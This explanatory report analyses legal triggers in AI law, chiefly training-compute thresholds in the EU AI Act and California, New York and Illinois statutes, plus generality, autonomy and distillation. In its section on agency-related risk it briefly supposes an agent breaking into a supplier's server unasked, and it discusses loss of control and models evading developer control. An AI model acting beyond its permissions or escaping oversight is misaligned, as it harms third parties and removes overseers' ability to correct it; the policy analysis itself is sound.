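# What compute thresholds, general-purpose categories and autonomy rules in AI law actually track

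## How a legal trigger works, and the three properties it may stand for

In AI law, a trigger is the test that determines whether a legal duty applies to a model, system, use or company. Laws need such tests because "artificial intelligence" covers spam filters, game-playing programs, chatbots and driverless taxis, and few people want the same rules for all of them. The European Union's AI Act and a number of US state laws rely on four main kinds of trigger: the amount of computation used to train a model, a finding that the model is general-purpose, a sensitive use listed in the law (such as hiring or credit), and, more rarely, the degree to which a system acts without human direction.

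Lawmakers want to prevent harm, but no statute can measure harm before it happens, so each test relies on something that lawmakers hope goes along with harm. Knowing how well these substitutes track harm has become more pressing with the spread of AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages to reach a goal. A law may cover an agent because its model took a great deal of computation to train, or because of the job the agent does, regardless of the agent's ability to act by itself.

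### Target, proxy and duty

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Drive no faster than 50 km/h" is a rule because its content is fixed before anyone drives. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and a court decides what it required after the accident. Rules take more work to write but less to apply each time, so they are worth the effort where the law applies often, a trade-off that *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) takes from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. Triggers are closer to rules. They sort cases in advance with little effort, and ideally a company can tell for itself whether a trigger applies to it.

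A numerical trigger is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Its examples from outside AI include US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. The asset figure stands in for the damage that the bank's failure would do to everyone else.

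A legal trigger has a target (the risk the law is meant to reduce), a proxy (an easily measured stand-in for that risk) and a duty (what the law requires once the test is met). Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), also distinguish between the metric, the value at which the law sets the threshold, and the function the threshold serves. A legislature can choose a sensible metric but set the value badly, or get both right but attach a duty that does not reduce the risk.

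Driving licences show how a proxy goes wrong. An ordinary EU car licence, category B, has long covered vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes, and drivers need a further licence for anything heavier. Weight is the proxy, and the extra training and testing is the duty. If the target is drivers who cannot handle their vehicle, the rule produces a false positive when it covers an electric van that handles like the diesel version but exceeds the limit because of its battery. The extra training isn't needed in that case. A new driver in a light, very fast sports car is a false negative, because the weight limit misses a dangerous case.

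The EU has since changed the rule. According to the European Commission's *Modernised EU rules on driving licences and driving disqualifications enter into force* (2025), category B will extend to 4.25 tonnes for alternatively fuelled vehicles, because they are often heavier than conventional ones. The directive also cites the need to cut emissions, so the change served a second aim. Nobody can count a trigger's errors without first settling its purpose. If the weight limit was meant to address the force of collisions, the electric van was never a false positive, because a heavier van hits harder in a crash whatever powers it.

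The legal terms for the two errors are over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) ties over-inclusiveness to the principle of proportionality, since a law should not burden cases that fall outside its objective, and under-inclusiveness to effectiveness. He finds both errors in existing definitions of AI. A definition that covers any system able to achieve goals includes harmless game-playing programs. It also excludes a plainly dangerous self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goals.

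Schuett also wants a legal definition to be precise and easy to apply using information people normally have, though both requirements are in tension with accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues add that timing matters. A developer can estimate training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) before training starts, but can learn how many people a model affects only after release. A duty about how to handle training data is of little use if the developer discovers after release that it applied. Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether outsiders can check the measurement. An earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders could not tell whether a company was exempt or ignoring the law.

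*From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Error can enter at either step, which is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as a very imperfect measure of risk and recommends it only as a first filter, followed by closer examination. A first filter can tolerate many false positives because the later examination will clear them, but false negatives are more serious because a model the filter misses is never examined again.

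### Capability, generality and agency

Three properties of AI systems come up repeatedly as what a trigger might stand for. *Capability* is how well a system performs tasks, regardless of how many it can do or who directs it. *Generality* is how many different kinds of task it can do. *Agency* is how far it pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over several steps. Laws usually use the word *autonomy*, which is one component of agency and means how far a system acts without human direction or approval.

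Large language models with tools tend to have a good deal of all three, which makes it easy to run them together. Simpler systems pull them apart:

- A program that diagnoses eye disease from scans can be highly capable. It does one thing, and it takes no action on the diagnosis.
- ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, could translate, advise, summarise and write code, so it had generality. It did many of these things unevenly, and it could not act online without a person to carry out what it suggested.
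- A cheap robot vacuum cleaner has some agency. It picks a route, works around the furniture and returns to its charger with nobody watching, though it has one job and may do it poorly.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science and derive four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Their autonomy scale adapts the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 2, a person must stay engaged and ready to take over. At level 3, the system does most tasks alone but needs human input for critical decisions, and at level 4 it needs no help in certain circumstances.

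The second dimension, efficacy, is the system's power to change its surroundings. It combines how much the system can alter with where it operates, whether in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. A system that can take only a few actions in the physical world scores 3, the same as one that can take a much wider range of actions but only through people. The third dimension, goal complexity, ranges from a single aim that the system pursues directly to many subgoals that it must balance and put in order. The fourth is generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then score four systems.

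| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are the two researchers' own judgements, and they say that good measurements for each dimension have yet to be developed, but the pattern is still informative. The driverless car scores highest on autonomy and efficacy, but lower on generality than a chatbot that can't take actions such as booking a taxi. AlphaGo has the same autonomy score as Claude with tools, but it can affect only a game of Go. Capability isn't scored separately. It is reflected partly in efficacy and partly in goal complexity, so AlphaGo's superhuman skill at Go hardly shows in its scores.

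Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as part of agency, though they acknowledge that some definitions they surveyed omit it. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, also leave it out and list five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. This disagreement is a reason to treat generality separately and to use "agency" for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's other three dimensions. Lassiter and Bent also report that the word "agent" still has no widely accepted definition. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and choice of tools.

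Autonomy alone is a poor measure of how much a system can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs in the background all day without supervision, so its autonomy is high, but it can affect almost nothing. The paper compares it with a second agent that has higher agency and lower autonomy, because it has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. The paper treats agency (what an agent can reach) and autonomy (when it must ask) as separate levers for governance.

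### Harm on the system's own initiative

Agency-related risk is the risk of harm from actions that a system takes on its own initiative, rather than from a person's use of its output. Suppose a company sets an agent to look for security holes in its own website. If a criminal takes over the account and points the agent at a bank, that is misuse. The risk is agency-related if the agent, without being asked, breaks into a supplier's server to get a password it needs. Both cases involve the same technical skill. Some cases are mixed, such as when a criminal tells an agent only to make money and leaves it to pick the victims.

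The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between malicious use and malfunctions, with a third category for effects on society as a whole, such as job losses. The match is not exact, because a chatbot that invents a legal precedent has malfunctioned, but the harm comes when a lawyer relies on that precedent. According to the report, the danger grows with agents because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

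Loss of control is the extreme case of agency-related risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Agency-related risk also includes cases where humans keep that ability, such as when an agent deletes the wrong folder and then stops when told to.

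Misuse risk depends mostly on what a system can do and who can get hold of it. Agency-related risk also depends on what the system has permission to access or change and whether anyone approves its steps, so a fairly weak system with broad permissions can do real damage.

### Model, system and use

Those permissions are separate from the model, and legal triggers differ in whether they attach to a model, a system or a use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workable boundary between models and systems for today's neural networks. A model consists of its trained parameters and architecture. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A use is what somebody does with the system. The same language model might be part of both a chatbot and a coding agent, and an employer might use the chatbot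 to rank job applicants.

The boundary between model and system determines who is responsible for what. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese companion app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. By contrast, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, a system, in 2023 over personal data used to train its underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, though the data may well have remained embedded in the model. Existing definitions give lawmakers limited help. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

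Capability and generality belong largely to the model, although tools can extend both. Autonomy arises mostly in the system, particularly in the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" for much the same thing.) Feng and colleagues show this by holding the model, the tools, the computer and the user's request constant and varying only the user's role. They get five levels of autonomy from one model, ranging from the user as operator, who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help, to the user as observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise uses separate scales for what an agent is able to do and what its owner allows it to do. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores autonomy from the code that runs the agent, without running it.

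Usage data support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. The longest stretches of unsupervised work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This rise was smooth across model releases, whereas it should have come in jumps if capability alone had caused it. The figures come from one company and mostly describe programmers.

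The model also plays some part in how autonomously it works. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic concludes that autonomy emerges from each deployment and is not a fixed property of a model or system.

The table lists the main triggers by layer and property. Two of them stand for none of the three properties because they concern the stakes for the people affected.

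| Trigger | What the law looks at | Attaches to | Property it is meant to stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold (10^25 FLOP in the EU; 10^26 operations in California, New York and Illinois) | Arithmetic operations used in training | Model | Capability |
| General-purpose category (EU) | Range of distinct tasks | Model | Generality |
| Designation on other grounds (EU, Annex XIII) | Size, data, test results, number of users and similar criteria | Model | Capability, together with reach |
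| High-risk category (EU) | Intended use, or role as a safety component | System, through its use | None: stakes for health, safety and rights |
| Consequential decision (US states) | Effect on access to work, credit, housing or health care | Use | None: stakes for the person concerned |
| Autonomy or automation rule | Degree of human direction or approval | System | Autonomy, one component of agency |

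## Training-compute thresholds and how the operations are counted

Developers estimate the total number of operations in a training run from either the model's design or the hardware that trained it. The law sets a fixed threshold for this estimate, which is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in three US states. Whether a model reaches the threshold also depends on which operations the law lets its developer leave out.

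### Two ways to estimate the total

For many large language models, the estimate from the design is a single multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training.

The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Two come from the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running sum. The other four come from the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters so that the next prediction is better. It calculates how each parameter affects the error and how that parameter's input affects the error, and each calculation takes two operations. The second result is used to work out the adjustments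 for the layer before.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 111 billion parameters to reach 10^25. Data counts each time the model trains on it. In another of the Commission's examples, the model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

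The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using the full parameter count overstates their compute. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the text. This is a small share of the total for large models unless the text is very long.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

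C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. At the same utilisation, 10,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips would take a little over three weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP.

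Developers in the EU may use either method, or another, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that is slightly over the threshold. Regulators also depend on developers for the figures, a weakness that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds in every regime it compares.

### What goes into the total

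The EU threshold applies to cumulative compute. The AI Act's recitals list pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model has produced) as examples of what this includes. As a general rule, the Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count, since developers may be unable to tell that data from other public data. When a developer builds a model by merging existing ones, the compute that trained those models counts too.

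Compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the total because it changes the model's parameters, strengthening whatever earned a good score when the model attempted tasks. The total excludes compute used to train a separate model to do the scoring. Developers may also leave out safety tests and failed experiments that informed the researchers but did not contribute to the model.

The US state definitions are shorter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same words. Neither definition mentions synthetic data, so a developer who uses a lot of compute to generate it may have a higher total under EU rules than under New York law.

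The operations used to run a trained model, called inference compute, don't count toward its legal total. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither the EU Act nor the former US federal rule attached any duty to inference compute. A model has the same total whether it answers one question or works as an agent on a task for a week.

The EU compute total can still rise after release if the provider keeps training the model. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main pre-training run as development of the same model, so later fine-tuning could push the total above the threshold. Providers have to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins, then keep tracking it.

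### Modifying somebody else's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the EU's systemic-risk tier. For other general-purpose models, it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough test for that category.

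The Commission chose a fraction because, as the formula shows, training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number would catch small changes to large models more readily than large changes to small ones. The modifier's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the law presumes that the new version is too, and the modifier takes on that tier's safety duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications today are large enough to reach the fraction.

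The one-third rule measures retraining, but much of what turns a model into an agent requires no retraining. A company could give an existing model a browser, a payment account and a scaffold that keeps it working overnight without using any training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, thought that adding a scaffold might make a company responsible as a modifier. The guidelines, published three months later, make this unlikely. They don't rule it out, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly.

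New York's law is more lenient toward companies that modify existing models. To be a "frontier developer", a company must itself have used, or intend to use, at least the threshold amount of compute on the model. A company that uses 4 × 10^25 operations to retrain a model that originally took 10^26 would become a provider in the EU, but would not be a frontier developer under the wording of the New York statute. The law also excludes companies that only host a model or build applications on it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

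### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models above the 10^26 threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal threshold of this kind has replaced it. California then used the same number in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed.

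| Law | Threshold | Applies from | Duties of all developers above it | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No revenue test |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments |
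| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | As in California, plus an ownership statement and a fee |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in New York | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also attaches safety duties to training compute. The statute leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations.

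In the EU, training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met or will meet the threshold. It can argue at the same time that the presumption does not hold for its model, for example by citing benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties apply while the Commission decides. It cannot rebut the presumption by promising safeguards to make a dangerous model safe, though the safeguards may help it meet its duties if the presumption stands.

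The state laws have no such procedure. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, however it performs. But the duties are lighter and mostly require disclosure. New York's original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendment removed that ban and a yearly audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois adopted an audit requirement in July, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the main difference between the three laws.

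Revenue is a second proxy, presumably for a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance. It is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. A well-funded start-up could train a model with more than 10^26 operations before it had many customers. It would then have to publish a short report on the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not a safety framework.

All three states direct these duties at "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of serious harm to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In such an incident, a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The last two largely concern a system acting on its own, so these laws do target some harm of that kind.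 But the trigger doesn't depend on what a system can do unsupervised, and the duties would not apply to a model below 10^26 operations even if it escaped its developer's control. The Illinois bill encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

### The deleted distillation clause

New York's amendment also narrowed the definition of a frontier model. The original law covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made from these models by "knowledge distillation" if their own compute cost more than $5 million. The final version omits the cost tests and the distillation clause.

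In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model. Sometimes the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to other possible answers. The student can gain much of the teacher's skill without the training that produced it.

Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 35 trillion tokens. By the 6 × P × D formula, its training took about 10^26 operations, enough to make it a frontier model. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens of training material. This takes 10^24 operations, because generation needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on that material takes another 1.8 × 10^23 operations.

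Under the EU rules, the student's total is about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, because the Commission counts the generation of private synthetic data but not the training of the teacher. Under the wording of New York's statute, the total may be only 1.8 × 10^23. Both figures are far below the thresholds. The deleted clause would not have covered this student either. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and runs at 50% utilisation, generating the material and training the student would cost about $2 million, which is below the clause's $5 million threshold. At that price, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could have covered larger students that used about a thirtieth of the compute in the main threshold.

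### How many models cross the lines

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. To forecast how many, Kumar and Manning first projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. This figure was a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one weighted three times as heavily. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

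Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models ever released above each threshold, with the 90% interval in brackets.

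| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning used the model to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside its interval. The model had been fitted to data from those years, so this check gives it only limited support. The forecast probably runs low because the database includes only models notable for their cost, popularity, performance or influence, but it also counts some models that will never reach the European market.

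When they wrote, Epoch AI counted about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that there were still only a handful above 10^26 by July 2026, and gives projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A handful in mid-2026 would mean the forecast was somewhat too high. Any such count is uncertain because developers of the largest models often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it.

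This growth is particularly awkward for the EU because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. By the end of 2028, if the median forecast is right, the Act will have presumed 165 models to be among the most advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

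Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which applies to any new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It covers a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Such a threshold suits a rule meant to keep a regulator's workload manageable, but it would release a model from scrutiny because others had become larger, even if the model was as dangerous as before.

### Ceilings in proposed treaties

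Proposals for international agreements use the same measure to set a ceiling above which training is banned. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which specify a number. The lowest ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets its ceiling at 10^25. The other two, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, allow training up to 10^27 but require a licence from 10^25. Their ceilings are higher than any threshold now in law, but crossing them would be prohibited, while crossing California's 10^26 threshold requires a developer to publish documents.

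The 10^24 ceiling comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superhuman AI a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft would also require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, exceed the ceiling but do not reach the EU's threshold.

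Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They set the compute ceiling low because they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. They expect better algorithms to produce more capable models with the same compute, so the draft also restricts research on such algorithms.

Self-reported figures would not be enough for a treaty between rivals, so the draft relies on tracking chips. It would bar anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24, so the cap would tightly limit how much training a small hidden cluster could do.

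Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most data centres of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is trying to hide them, mainly from satellite images of their cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. A cluster of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks, but would need more than six years to reach 10^26.

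## How well training compute tracks capability and agency

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute can generally do more. This assumption is reliable for models whose training compute differs by several powers of ten, but much less reliable for models from different years or models trained by different methods. Training compute is even less closely related to agency, because agency also depends on what people allow a system to do.

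### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler set out the case in *Training Compute Thresholds*. It begins with scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have observed between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. A common form is:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the error that no amount of compute removes. A and α are constants that researchers fit to data for one kind of model and one way of training it. If α were 0.05, ten times as much compute would reduce the removable part of the loss by about 11%. Doubling the compute would reduce it by only about 3%, which is one reason to set thresholds at powers of ten.

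Models with a lower loss usually do better on real tasks. More capable models usually carry more risk, since people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and will rely on them more. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is only approximate. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and some skills seem to appear suddenly even though the loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with an attack.

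They still favour compute because the alternatives are harder to use. Developers know the compute figure before training starts, so they can protect the model from theft during the run. Test results come later, and developers can sometimes tune a model to a particular test. A company that rents out chips could confirm the compute figure without seeing the model's design or data. As long as training methods stay the same, a developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold ends up with a weaker model.

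Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, so the thresholds spared universities and small companies. This protection weakens as chips improve. The amount of machine-learning computation a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years, and at that rate a 10^26 run would cost $7 million after about seven years.

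Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the compute threshold only as a first filter. Developers of models above it would have to report them, test them and take a few precautions, and the test results would then determine which safeguards they have to keep. A cruder measure should trigger lighter and less final duties. The EU's procedure for contesting the presumption of systemic risk fits this scheme, but the US state laws have no second stage.

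### Hooker's objection and the reply from process rules

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that compute thresholds are short-sighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Much of her evidence comes from small models that outperformed larger ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

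These comparisons count only parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as much data. Some of the small models' success may therefore come from using more compute than their size suggests. Hooker credits most of their success to better data and training methods, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

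Her other objections don't depend on the leaderboard. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers have a poor record of predicting the scale at which a particular skill will appear. Two models with the same compute total get the same treatment even if only one has been trained to behave safely. Finally, the total describes a single model, but many products chain several models together or give a model tools, and models perform better with tools.

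Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker gives too little attention to what the thresholds are for. Both sides describe compute as a crude proxy for risk. Hooker says the relationship between compute and risk is already changing rapidly, while Heim and Koessler expect the proxy to get worse gradually. They also disagree about how much this crudeness matters when the proxy is mainly used to decide which models deserve a closer look.

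*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) approaches that second disagreement by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A ban that relies on a weak proxy may prohibit something harmless, whereas a registration requirement that relies on the same proxy at worst makes a company do some unnecessary paperwork. The government also learns from registration who is building what, and can use that evidence to write better rules.

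This is a good answer to worries about false positives but a weaker one to worries about false negatives. If a register omits a dangerous model, the government learns nothing about that model from it, and officials may worry less about the model because it isn't listed.

The argument also supports some compute rules more than others. California, New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure, so relying on a weak proxy does little harm there. The EU also requires developers to reduce systemic risks, which can cost far more than disclosure. The treaty proposals would ban training above a ceiling, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

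### What loosens the link

The constants in a scaling law are specific to a training method. With a better method or cleaner data, the same compute produces a lower loss. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early case for regulating through compute, acknowledged that progress in hardware and software would weaken many such rules by making a given level of capability cheaper to reach.

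If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then after about two years a run of 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as one that used to take 10^26. This is a reason to lower a threshold over time, but the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it, and a regulator can't do both with a single threshold.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

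Outsiders can't easily check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Faster progress can come from larger training runs as well as better methods. But if AI research agents are improving the methods, a fixed threshold will go out of date sooner than past trends suggest.

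Distillation also weakens the link, because the student's total leaves out most of the compute behind its skills. In the previous section's example, the student's total under EU rules was about 1% of the teacher's. How much of the teacher's skill the student keeps depends on the task, and only testing can show it. Heim and Koessler assume a fixed training method when they argue that less compute means a weaker model, but distillation changes the method. The threshold still applies to the teacher, so the missing compute matters most when a different company trains or releases the student.

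Reinforcement learning changes what a model gains from each unit of training compute. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, even though later enhancements could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They thought such enhancements were unlikely to move a model ahead by several generations.

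Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist picks a new line of research. The EU and the state laws include this compute in their totals, but a total doesn't distinguish operations spent predicting text from operations spent practising tasks. Two models with the same total could therefore differ considerably in how well they carry a task through to the end.

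A model uses inference compute after its training total is fixed. It can reason at length before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* illustrates the possible effect with a skill that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts.

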